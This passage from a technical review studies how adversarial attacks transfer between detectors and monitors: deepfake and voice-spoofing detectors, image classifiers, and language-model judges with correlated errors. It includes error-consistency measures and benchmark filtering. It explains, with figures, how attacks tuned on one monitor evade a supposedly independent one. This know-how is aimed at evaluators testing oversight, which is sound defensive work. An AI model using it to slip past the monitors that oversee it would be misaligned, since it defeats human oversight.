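Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019, which starts from the training data. As *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarizes it, adversarial examples arise because models rely on features that help predict the right answer but are fragile, and many of these features mean nothing to a person.

Suppose most of the fraudulent emails in a training set came from software that puts two spaces after every full stop. Two monitors trained on that set might both learn to treat double spaces as a sign of fraud, even if their designs were very different, and a fraudster who typed single spaces would get past both. This explanation is compatible with the gradient result, since relying on the same fragile features is one reason two gradients would point the same way, but it suggests that shared data should matter more than shared design.

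*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this account is incomplete. It distinguishes attacks that add or remove such features from "adversarial bugs", which do neither. Models trained to resist attacks did well against the bugs but failed once the changes were large enough to alter the predictive features. *RobustBlack* (2024) had already listed at least six explanations for transfer, including gradient similarity and fragile features.

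### Sixty deepfake detectors

Many earlier experiments compared a few complete systems that differed in several ways at once, so they couldn't show which differences mattered. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied the differences separately by training 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each covered one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth combined them.

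They then used two attacks to tune 2,000 fake images against every detector, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The first, AutoAttack, combines several standard methods. The second, CW-EOT, has to work on average across small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, so it can't depend much on exact pixel positions.

Direct attacks succeeded on more than 99% of the fakes that the detectors had originally caught. Transferred attacks succeeded on only 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT, averaged over all 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors. The table shows the increase in transfer success, in percentage points, when two detectors shared a property and the researchers held their other properties fixed.

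| What the two detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. Shared design mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and data mattered most for CW-EOT. So the same two detectors can be alike for one attack and not very alike for another. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared design makes detectors' scores respond similarly to tiny changes to an image, whereas detectors trained on shared data learn the same cues. They didn't measure gradients, so this is a conjecture. If it's correct, both of the older explanations are partly right, but for different attacks.

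Despite the low averages, attacks succeeded 64.5% of the time on average when the researchers picked the most successful one for each image, using only sources that had neither the evaluated detector's design nor its full set of training fakes. That is an upper limit, because they chose from 60 or 80 versions of each image after seeing the evaluated detector's scores. An attacker without that feedback would do worse. But a monitor that catches 93% of attacks from a typical source could still miss most attacks by someone who has many sources and can see which attempts work.

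These detectors were not especially good, with an average AUROC of 75.3% on the full mixture of manipulations and 62.6% on fakes made from a different collection of videos. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure the effect of the random seed, which was large enough to matter in the reward-model experiment.

### Does transfer have a preferred direction?

If simple models are better to practise on, attacks should transfer better from simple models to complex ones than the other way around. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) reports this pattern among 20 convolutional image classifiers. Of the 14 attacks tested, 8 transferred best from AlexNet, a small early network. The large RegNet_X_32GF was the easiest to fool with all 14 attacks, which had an average success rate of 87% against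 it, compared with 68% against the compact SqueezeNet.

But some of their numbers are hard to interpret as transfer. Direct attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, yet 10 of the 14 attacks averaged even higher when transferred. Part of that success may have come from something other than tuning, such as images the networks would have got wrong anyway.

Mamede and colleagues found no direction in which attacks consistently transferred better. They compared transfer from transformers to convolutional networks with the reverse, and did the same for the two kinds of pretraining and for broad and narrow training sets. None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was 6.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 13.2. They didn't vary complexity within one design, so the older finding could still hold for models of the same design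 that differ in complexity. Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than the other between two individual models, even if there is no such difference between their groups.

### Robust training and oversized attacks

Shared design matters much less when only one of two models has been trained to resist attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier with a robust version trained on adversarial examples. It used a basic gradient attack that changed pixel values by at most 4/255. Attacks tuned on the ordinary version fooled it every time but fooled the robust version on only 0.4% of images. Attacks tuned on the robust version fooled it on 32.2% of images and the ordinary version on 5.6%. The deepfake detectors all had ordinary training, which may be why shared design had such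 a clear effect among them.

Robust models with different architectures also shared weaknesses. Across four robust classifiers, attacks made against one model and tried on another succeeded 10% to 32% as often as attacks made directly against the target. Attacks transferred less between ordinary classifiers, where those that always fooled ResNet-50 fooled the others 2.8% of the time on average.

The effect was much larger for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Attacks tuned through one purifier succeeded an average of 80.4% of the time against others based on filtering, compression or image generation. All of these systems used the same classifier after the cleaning step. That helps attacks transfer, but it can't fully explain the result, because attacks tuned through weak purifiers did poorly against stronger ones. Defences designed for the same kind of robustness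 may also share the same remaining weaknesses.

The paper also found that common test methods exaggerate transfer. Many studies let attackers change pixel values by up to 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. Under those rules, the strongest specialised attack tuned on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other classifiers 71.9% of the time. The rate was 14.3% when the limit was 4/255, and 11.7% when the limit stayed at 16/255 but the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer. Large changes can damage an image so much that classifiers fail for unrelated reasons.

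Text monitors have a similar problem when rewording removes the harm, as it often did in ToxiGen. Evaluators can have people rate the attacks and also test B on random changes of the same size.

### Different internals, same behaviour

Two monitors can work differently inside and still fail on exactly the same inputs. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. A network converts an input x into a list of internal values, φ(x), and outputs their weighted sum, w · φ(x). A second network multiplies these values by a matrix Q⁻¹ and changes its weights to Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input works equally well on both.

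An attack that instead changed the internal values directly, by an amount δ, would have the same effect on both networks only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. If Q is a random rotation and each network has 512 internal values, the best attack on one network has, on average, about 3.5% as much effect on the other, and that effect is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

The researchers also trained ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, each with about 95% accuracy on a standard set of small images. Attacks on the input worked nearly as well on new networks as on the ones they were tuned on, but attacks on internal values rarely transferred. The input attacks had to produce a specific wrong answer, so they are unlikely to have transferred just by damaging the images in general.

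Outside attackers can normally change only the input, so comparing networks' internals may be a poor way to predict whether attacks transfer. Klause and Bunzel tested one such comparison, centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Scores for their 20 networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 and had no consistent relationship to transfer. A decision tree predicted transfer well for two groups of attacks, but success rates in those groups barely varied. The tree was also given each network's number of layers, which may have been enough to identify many of the networks.

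### Measuring shared errors

The alternative is to compare what monitors get right and wrong. Simple agreement isn't enough, because two accurate monitors agree most of the time just by both being right. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

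κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which both monitors are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the monitors' accuracies.

Suppose two monitors each catch 900 of 1,000 attacks, with these invented results:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 850 | 50 |
| **A misses** | 50 | 50 |

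The two monitors are both right or both wrong on 900 cases, so c_obs is 0.90. By chance they would agree on a fraction 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Both monitors miss the same 50 attacks, whereas independent monitors would both miss about 10.

In the two-monitor model, a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to an r of about 0.74, which is enough for many attacks to carry over. If an evaluator keeps whichever of 100 candidates A rates least suspicious, B's catch rate falls from 90% to about 22%.

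Kappa is 0 for independent monitors and 1 for monitors with identical errors, but its limits depend on accuracy. Two monitors that are each 90% accurate and never make the same mistake have a kappa of −0.11, not −1. If one is 90% accurate and the other 80%, kappa can't exceed 0.62. Evaluators should calculate kappa on attacks alone, at the thresholds the operators use. In a pool of mostly harmless cases, it would mainly measure shared false alarms.

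Goel and colleagues developed a related measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), for models that answer multiple-choice questions. CAPA counts two models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing, whereas error consistency counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. CAPA also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer. It calculates observed agreement as the chance that two answers, one drawn from each model's probabilities, would match, then corrects for chance with a formula of the same form as the one for error consistency.

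A monitor that only flags or passes a case has one way to be wrong, so without probabilities CAPA is the same as error consistency. Using probabilities adds information, but it can give two identical monitors a CAPA of 0. For example, if both give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every case, their observed agreement is 0.82, which is also the agreement expected by chance. For monitors that output suspicion scores, the correlation between their scores on attacks is a useful second check.

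### Capable language models make similar mistakes

Many monitors are now language models or built from them, so the errors that language models share matter here. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions accounted for little of it.

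They also found that nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference extended beyond models from the judge's own family and remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

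*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with more models. The study covered 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, Helm, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13% for random choices, and 60% on Helm, compared with 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably exceed the rates for random choices.

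On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of sharing a developer was not significant.

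The measure used by Kim and colleagues doesn't work for monitors that only flag or pass a case, since two monitors that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer. The two papers also cover models that are now well behind the best. But if the trend has continued, an evaluator who replaces one strong model with another may get less variety than before.

### From ordinary errors to tuned attacks

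If the attacker only picks from a pool of ordinary candidates, it is reasonable to conclude that monitors with few shared errors on ordinary cases will also have few shared weaknesses to tuned attacks, because the correlation within that pool is the r that determines how far B's score falls. This conclusion is much less reliable if the attacker rewrites the candidates.

Two monitors' scores can look unrelated in ordinary cases even though the same attacks work on both. For example, monitors A and B might each compute a weighted sum of the same three features, with weights (1, 0, 5) for A and (0, 1, 5) for B. If the features vary independently in ordinary cases, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.02, the correlation between the monitors' scores is about 0.01, but the cosine similarity between their gradients is 0.96. An attacker who can change all three features freely will mostly change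 the third, which has the largest weight in both monitors, so an attack tuned on A will work almost as well on B as one tuned on B itself.

Two monitors' scores can also be highly correlated when the cosine between their weights is negative. With two features, the first varying a lot and the second very little as before, weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) give a correlation of 0.98 and a cosine of −0.92. These monitors rank ordinary cases almost identically, but an attack tuned to lower one monitor's suspicion score raises the other's.

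The image experiments provide some evidence that this happens in practice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only images that every classifier in a comparison got right before the attack, so the classifiers did not differ in their ordinary errors on those images. Yet with a limit of 16/255, the same basic attack fooled the ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time when tuned on a robust classifier and 6.2% when tuned on ResNet-50. In the deepfake study, the effect of shared training data was six times as large with one attack as with the other, so no single measure of overlap on ordinary cases could have predicted both results.

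Predicting whether a particular attack will transfer is harder still. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that this was nearly impossible to do reliably for an unseen model. It is better to test transfer directly by tuning some attacks on each monitor and scoring them with the other.

### Why a different brand isn't enough

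Holding out a monitor from another company, as evaluators often do, may not provide much of an independent check. On HELM, models from different developers agreed on their errors almost as often as otherwise similar models from the same developer.

Products from different companies may also share a pretrained model or training data, even if their names don't show it. Any developer can fine-tune a publicly available model, and in the deepfake study, shared pretraining helped attacks transfer even after the models were fine-tuned separately. Two companies may also use the same public datasets or collect labels from the same third model.

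Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on Helm, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An evaluator who tuned attacks on one and held out the other as an independent check would probably have been testing nearly the same system twice.

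Before relying on a held-out monitor, an evaluator should ask which base model, training data and labels it uses. If the vendor won't answer, comparing its errors case by case with those of the monitor used to tune the attacks can reveal that the two are closely related, although a low overlap doesn't rule out shared weaknesses.

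## Three voice-spoofing detectors scored on each other's attacks

The most direct way to find out whether attacks carry over from one monitor to another is to tune a set of attacks on each monitor and score every monitor on every set. The results form a cross-scoring table, with one row per target monitor and one column per evaluated monitor. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) includes such a table for three detectors of fake speech. The attack is an audio filter tuned to make one detector classify fake recordings as genuine.

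Two of the detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, use designs that later became ASVspoof 5 baselines. RawNet2 is a neural network that works directly on the sound wave. AASIST has the same early layers, followed by newer ones that combine information across time and frequency. Panariello and colleagues call the third detector SSL because it is built on wav2vec 2.0, a large speech model pretrained by self-supervised learning. Only SSL was trained on speech from outside the ASVspoof 2019 collection, which supplied all the recordings for the experiment.

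The fake recordings came from 13 speech generators absent from the detectors' training data. For each generator and detector, the researchers tuned filters on half of the recordings and measured their effect on the other half. They tested seven filter lengths, from 65 to 4,097 coefficients. Longer filters can change the sound in finer detail, but they distort the speech more. The table shows equal error rates (EERs, lower is better) for filters with 513 coefficients, with direct attacks in bold.

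| Filter tuned on | AASIST | RawNet2 | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71% | 3.29% | 1.01% |
| AASIST | **13.87%** | 11.18% | 0.19% |
| RawNet2 | 0.93% | **21.95%** | 0.97% |
| SSL | 0.08% | 11.25% | **6.98%** |

These EERs probably understate the harm to an operator, because each one uses a threshold chosen after the attack. Suppose RawNet2's operator kept the threshold that gave an EER of 3.29% on unfiltered recordings. RawNet2 would still reject 3.29% of genuine recordings, because the filter doesn't change them, but it would accept more than 21.95% of the filtered fakes.

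### The best detector depends on the target

AASIST is the best of the three detectors on unfiltered recordings and when the filters are tuned on SSL. When the filters are tuned on AASIST, it is the worst, and SSL is far ahead of both others. When they are tuned on RawNet2, AASIST and SSL are practically tied. They are 0.04 points apart, which could easily be chance, and the paper gives no error bars. Three evaluators who each tuned filters on a different detector would therefore disagree about which detector is best.

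A comparison can still mislead if it leaves out the detector the attacks were tuned on. If an evaluator tuned filters on RawNet2 and compared only AASIST and SSL on the transferred attacks, both would have an EER below 1%. Those low EERs wouldn't show that the two detectors withstand this kind of attack, because direct attacks with filters of the same length raise AASIST's EER to 13.87% and SSL's to 6.98%.

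A more cautious summary is the worst entry in each column, which is 6.98% for SSL, 13.87% for AASIST and 21.95% for RawNet2. That puts SSL first and AASIST second, the reverse of their order on unfiltered recordings. However, the order also depends on the filter length:

| Filter length | AASIST, worst entry | RawNet2, worst entry | SSL, worst entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5.54% | 15.59% | 8.33% |
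| 129 | 8.15% | 20.71% | 9.53% |
| 257 | 9.73% | 21.46% | 6.81% |
| 513 | 13.87% | 21.95% | 6.98% |
| 1,025 | 12.71% | 21.91% | 12.30% |
| 2,049 | 9.36% | 23.93% | 10.91% |
| 4,097 | 6.62% | 19.18% | 11.15% |

SSL's worst entry is the lowest of the three detectors' at three lengths, and AASIST's is the lowest at the other four. Since an attacker can choose the length, the most relevant figure is the highest in each column: 12.30% for SSL, 13.87% for AASIST and 23.93% for RawNet2. SSL still comes first, but its lead over AASIST shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.6. Only RawNet2's last place looks secure, because it is the weakest at every length.

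### Attacks that made detection easier

Some of the filters made detectors they weren't tuned on more accurate. Filters tuned on SSL reduced AASIST's EER from 0.71% to 0.08% at length 513 and kept it at or below 0.23% at all seven lengths. Filters tuned on AASIST reduced SSL's EER from 1.01% to between 0.15% and 0.26% at lengths 513, 1,025 and 2,049.

Panariello and colleagues don't explain this. One likely reason is that only fake recordings go through the filter, so any trace it leaves helps a detector that the filter wasn't tuned to fool. An evaluator who used SSL as a stand-in for AASIST would be testing AASIST on attacks that were easier to detect than ordinary fakes. The evaluator could notice this by scoring the same recordings without the filter. Without the 0.71% for comparison, an EER of 0.08% on tuned attacks looks like great robustness.

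### Transfer that runs mostly one way

At length 513, filters tuned on AASIST raised RawNet2's EER by 7.9 points, which is 42% of the 18.7-point rise from direct attacks. Filters tuned on RawNet2 raised AASIST's EER by 0.2 points, less than 2% of the rise from direct attacks, and didn't push AASIST's EER above 2.35% at any length. This is the pattern to expect if RawNet2's score has the larger gradient, but the researchers didn't measure gradients.

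Filters tuned on AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to 11.18%, and filters tuned on SSL raised it to 11.25%. AASIST shares its early layers with RawNet2, but SSL has a completely different front end, so the shared layers may not be why AASIST's filters work on RawNet2. Shared layers should also help filters transfer in the other direction, from RawNet2 to AASIST. RawNet2 may be sensitive to filtering of any kind. Random filters of similar strength would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report trying any. The shared layers may matter more for long filters. At length 2,049, filters tuned on AASIST raised RawNet2's EER to 23.93%, while those tuned on SSL raised it to only 8.98%.

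### A direct search that fell short

Filters of the same length tuned on RawNet2 itself raised its EER to only 16.19%, compared with 23.93% for the transferred filters. A direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one, because an attacker with access to the monitor could always use the transferred attack instead. The direct search therefore missed much more damaging filters, so the 16.19% reflects the limits of the search as much as the robustness of RawNet2.

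The direct attacks alone are reason for the same caution. Adding zeros to both ends of a 513-coefficient filter turns it into a 2,049-coefficient filter with the same effect on the sound. The best long filter must therefore be at least as damaging as the best short one, so neither detector can be safer against longer filters. Yet the EER from direct attacks on RawNet2 fell from 21.95% at length 513 to 16.19% at 2,049 and 11.92% at 4,097. For AASIST, it fell from 13.87% at length 513 to 6.62% at 4,097.

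There are two plausible causes. The search made 15 passes through the tuning recordings for every filter length, even though a longer filter has more coefficients to set. The researchers also selected each final filter by how many fakes the detector gave a probability above 0.5 of being genuine. The EER threshold can differ from 0.5, so the filter that did best by this count wasn't necessarily the one that raised the EER most. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

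An evaluator who ran only the direct attack at length 2,049 would have had no reason to doubt the 16.19% figure. Here the transferred attacks were useful mainly as a check on the direct search.

### When the voice also has to match

A caller who wants to get into somebody else's bank account has to sound both real and like that person. A filter that distorts the speech too much may get past the detector but fail the speaker check. Panariello and colleagues tested this by combining each detector's score with the score from a speaker verification system, which compares a voice with earlier recordings of the customer. They used filters with 257 coefficients, which degraded the combined systems the most on average.

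| Filter tuned on | AASIST and speaker check | RawNet2 and speaker check | SSL and speaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.23% | 2.62% | 1.46% |
| AASIST | **11.21%** | 6.91% | 1.46% |
| RawNet2 | 0.82% | **6.96%** | 1.46% |
| SSL | 0.82% | 3.99% | **1.57%** |

At this length, the direct attack on SSL raised the EER of SSL alone from 1.01% to 6.81%, but raised the combined system's EER by only 0.11 points. The researchers attribute this to the distortion needed to fool SSL, which is so great that the voice no longer matches the target speaker's. In the combined system, AASIST has the highest worst-case EER, at 11.21%, although RawNet2 was clearly the weakest detector on its own.

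The researchers acknowledge that the exact figures depend on the mix of test cases, because real recordings of the wrong person are counted along with the fakes. But the change in ranking is a good reason to check that tuned attacks still do what the attacker needs.

### What ASVspoof calls a false alarm

The ASVspoof papers reverse the usual meanings of two common terms. Most people who write about monitors treat the attack as the thing to detect, but ASVspoof, like speaker verification, treats genuine speech that way.

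| What happens | Usual term for a monitor | ASVspoof's term |
|---|---|---|
| The detector accepts a fake recording | Miss | False alarm |
| The detector rejects a genuine recording | False alarm | Miss |

The EER is the same under both conventions, but the main measure in ASVspoof 5 is not. That measure is 1.9 times the share of genuine recordings rejected plus the share of fakes accepted. The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording (0.95/0.05 divided by 10).

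A detector that rejects 2% of genuine recordings and accepts 10% of fakes has a cost of 0.138. Swapping the two rates raises the cost to 0.21. The organisers gave rejected genuine speakers more weight than accepted fakes, but a reader who took "miss" in its usual sense would think the reverse.

### How much tuning ASVspoof 5 contained

ASVspoof 5 has no cross-scoring table, because its organisers scored every detector on a single attack set. The gap to explain is between the baselines and the best entries. The baselines had error rates of 29.12% (AASIST) and 36.04% (RawNet2). The best entries had 8.61% in the closed condition, which allowed only the supplied training data, and 2.59% in the open condition, which also allowed outside data and pretrained models.

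Contributors could practise on stand-ins with the same designs and training set as the baselines. In their later description of the database, Wang and colleagues call the use of these stand-ins "modest", probably because it took a lot of work and it wasn't obvious how to change a speech generator to fool a detector. They describe three teams that each tested a generator over several rounds. Only one team chose the version with the highest detector error, and the organisers put that generator in the development set, not in the set that decided the results. The other two teams chose versions based on the errors of a speaker verification system.

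The filter attacks were tuned much more heavily. Four of the 16 attacks in the final set used 1,025-coefficient filters from Panariello and colleagues' method, tuned on an AASIST detector. That detector may have been the baseline itself, since the paper refers readers to its description of the baselines for details.

Two attacks in the final set use the same generator, one with such a filter and one without, so comparing them isolates the filter's effect. The filter raised the AASIST baseline's EER from 16.44% to 50.02% and RawNet2's from 22.58% to 57.64%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to score fakes as more genuine than real recordings. As in the 2023 experiment, filters tuned on AASIST also made RawNet2 much less accurate.

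Two of the other filter attacks started from generators in the development set, which the organisers hadn't compressed, so the comparison is less clean. AASIST's EER rose from 7.14% to 32.78% with one and fell from 78.90% to 33.70% with the other.

Even so, the filters can't explain most of the gap between AASIST and the best closed entry. AASIST's EERs on the 16 attacks average 28.2%, close to its overall EER of 29.12%. Without the four attacks that used a filter tuned on AASIST, its average falls to 24.4%, and RawNet2's falls from 35.5% to 32.6%. Removing those four attacks would narrow the 20-point gap by about four points, or less if the best entry also had higher EERs on them.

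### Other reasons for the gap

**New recordings** are one possible cause of the higher error rates. Earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers recorded in one studio, whereas ASVspoof 5 used nearly 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks with their own equipment. AASIST's EER rose from 0.71% on the unfiltered 2019 recordings to 17.83% on the ASVspoof 5 development set, which contained no filter attacks or compressed recordings. The generators also changed between the two editions, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase was due to the recordings.

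**Stronger speech synthesis** is a less plausible explanation, at least if "stronger" means newer. The hardest attack for both baselines was MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of a person's real speech, leaving joins that people can easily hear. AASIST had an equal error rate (EER) of 59.99% on it. The easiest attack was XTTS, a recent voice cloner, at 8.93%.

Better training helped. According to the organisers' 2026 analysis of the results, one team in the closed condition averaged four detectors built on AASIST, and another combined four built on AASIST and RawNet2. Their EERs were 14.75% and 14.33%, about half that of the AASIST baseline, although they used the same designs as the stand-ins. Both teams had also trained on altered copies of the recordings, for example with compression added. So a detector can share a stand-in's design and still have an EER well below 30%. But the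 altered copies may also have changed how the detectors respond to filters, which would have made them less similar to the stand-ins. The best closed entry had trained on recordings with the high frequencies filtered out, which might have helped it against the filter attacks in particular.

**Pretraining on outside speech** has the strongest evidence. The team with an EER of 14.33% in the closed condition won the open condition with 2.59%, using detectors built on a large version of wav2vec 2.0. Another team used no pretrained model and had an EER of 9.18% in both conditions, which placed it second in the closed condition but 26th in the open one.

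Systems without pretraining have not always improved since 2024. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, tested a new design that verifies the speaker and rejects fakes in one step. With conventional front ends, it had a cost of about 0.60 on ASVspoof 5, slightly worse than the 0.57 of the better 2024 baseline for that task. The best open entry, which could use pretraining, had a cost of 0.08. The best closed entry, which could not, still reached 0.28 by combining many detectors, so pretraining isn't the only way to improve. Tan and colleagues used a single system and didn't add altered copies of the training data.

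Pretraining also made the open entries less like the stand-ins, none of which used a pretrained speech model. The 2023 table suggests how much this could matter. With filters of 1,025 coefficients, the length used in ASVspoof 5, SSL's EER was 0.15% when the filters were tuned on AASIST and 12.30% when they were tuned on SSL itself. ASVspoof 5 used different recordings, so these numbers don't carry over, but it included no test like the second one. Its open entries could be better detectors, or they could just be unlike the detectors the attacks were tuned on, and probably both are partly true. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would have needed filters tuned with equal effort on a pretrained detector.

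### Newer detectors on the same attacks

Results for individual attacks are more informative than the overall EER. In the organisers' 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the top three closed entries ranked differently from one attack to another. The best closed entry did better on two of the filtered attacks than on the unfiltered versions, although most entries did worse. One of these attacks used a filter against a speaker verification system, and the other combined filters against a detector and a speaker verification system. This is another case of tuned attacks becoming easier for a detector they weren't tuned on.

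*Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) gives equal error rates (EERs) for all 16 attacks. Its detector uses a speech model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of recordings. The paper describes the detector as using only the supplied data, but the pretraining makes it comparable to the open entries. The detector was trained with all seven types of compression in the paper's test set. The table compares it with the AASIST baseline on ten of the attacks.

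| Attack | AASIST baseline | Farhadipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS | 16.44% | 0.76% |
| The same, with a filter tuned on AASIST | 50.02% | 3.48% |
| Voice converter based on wav2vec 2.0 | 31.35% | 0.88% |
| The same, with a filter tuned on a speaker verifier | 27.60% | 4.16% |
| ToucanTTS | 17.63% | 1.49% |
| The same, with a filter tuned on a speaker verifier | 27.48% | 4.97% |
| DiffVC | 21.01% | 1.61% |
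| The same, with a filter tuned on a speaker verifier | 19.50% | 4.16% |
| MaryTTS | 59.99% | 3.22% |
| YourTTS | 32.10% | 7.74% |
| All 16 attacks | 29.12% | 3.60% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Farhadipour and colleagues used the part of the test set designed for telephone calls, which leaves out some kinds of compression. The changes within each column are more informative. The effect on the AASIST baseline depended heavily on what the filter was tuned on. The filter tuned on AASIST raised the baseline's EER by 33.6 points, while the three tuned only on a speaker verifier changed it by −3.8, +9.9 and −1.5 points.

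For the newer detector, it hardly mattered which system a filter was tuned on. The filter tuned on AASIST raised its EER by 2.7 points, and the other three raised it by 3.3, 3.5 and 2.6 points. The speaker verifier isn't designed to detect fakes, so these increases look like a general effect of distorting the sound rather than a sign that the detector shares AASIST's particular weaknesses. The comparison is imperfect because the filters tuned on the speaker verifier are more complex and fitted to each speaker. If this interpretation is right, the 3.48% shows how the newer detector performs on filtered speech, but gives little idea of how it would perform against an attacker who tuned attacks against it.

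YourTTS, a voice cloner that anyone can download, was the hardest attack for the newer detector, although it involved no filter. It was also the hardest for the open entries in 2024. MaryTTS was the hardest for the baselines but among the easiest for the open entries. An attack set's difficulty therefore depends on the type of detector, even when nobody has tuned the attacks with a filter.

Wang and colleagues also tested four of the top five open entries on older collections. The entries had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample of ASVspoof 5, but between 16% and 27% on a sample of ASVspoof 2019. Nobody had tuned the 2019 attacks against detectors. AASIST, which was trained on 2019 data, had an EER of 0.71% on the unfiltered 2019 recordings. How closely the test recordings match the training recordings can evidently change a score as much as tuning does.

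## Rankings on tests built to defeat particular models

In the voice experiments, researchers altered recordings until a detector accepted them. A test can favour some models over others even without altered items, because its builders choose which items to keep. Builders of benchmarks, the standard question sets for ranking language models, have often chosen items that an existing model got wrong. By about 2020, models had outscored people on several popular benchmarks, so builders needed harder items to keep measuring progress.

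Test builders have two common ways of finding hard items. One is to start with a large pool of items and remove those that are easy for a model. The other is to have people write new items and try each one on a model until it gets one wrong. The model whose errors guide the choice is the target model, and it has the same role as a target monitor. Because benchmarks are easy to rerun, researchers have compared far more models, both as targets and as test-takers, than the three voice detectors.

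### Filtering with AFLite

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for a set of common-sense questions with two possible answers. One question asks who had less time to get ready for school, given that Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The filter then worked as follows:

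1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, and discard those questions.
2. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right answer from the embedding, each on a different random 10,000 questions, and have each classifier predict the answers to the questions it wasn't trained on.
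4. For each question, calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, or fewer if fewer have a share of at least 75%.
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

This left 12,282 questions. The filtering was meant to remove questions with giveaway patterns their writers hadn't noticed. In one removed pair, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks, and the question is which of the two it found exciting. A classifier can get this right by matching the positive word "exciting" to the toys the monkey loves, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

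Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out what the filter approximates. Ideally, builders would check every subset of at least a given size and keep the one on which classifiers using the embeddings predict worst, but there are far too many subsets. The expected accuracy on a subset is a sum of one predictability score per item, so a reasonable shortcut is to remove the highest-scoring items and then recalculate the scores. Recalculating makes the remaining items harder to predict. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left after a single pass with a single model, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

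In *WinoGrande*, RoBERTa scored highest of the models tested, even though the questions were filtered using its embeddings. It got 79.1%, compared with 64.9% for the older model BERT and 94.0% for people. Both models had also trained on the questions that the filter removed, and without that training they did no better than guessing. But one filtered set can't show how much filtering with RoBERTa's embeddings lowered its score.

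Le Bras and colleagues provide the missing comparison for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They filtered SNLI with three sets of embeddings, one from ESIM, an older kind of network. The table shows accuracy on the remaining items.

| Embeddings used by the filter | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
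|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
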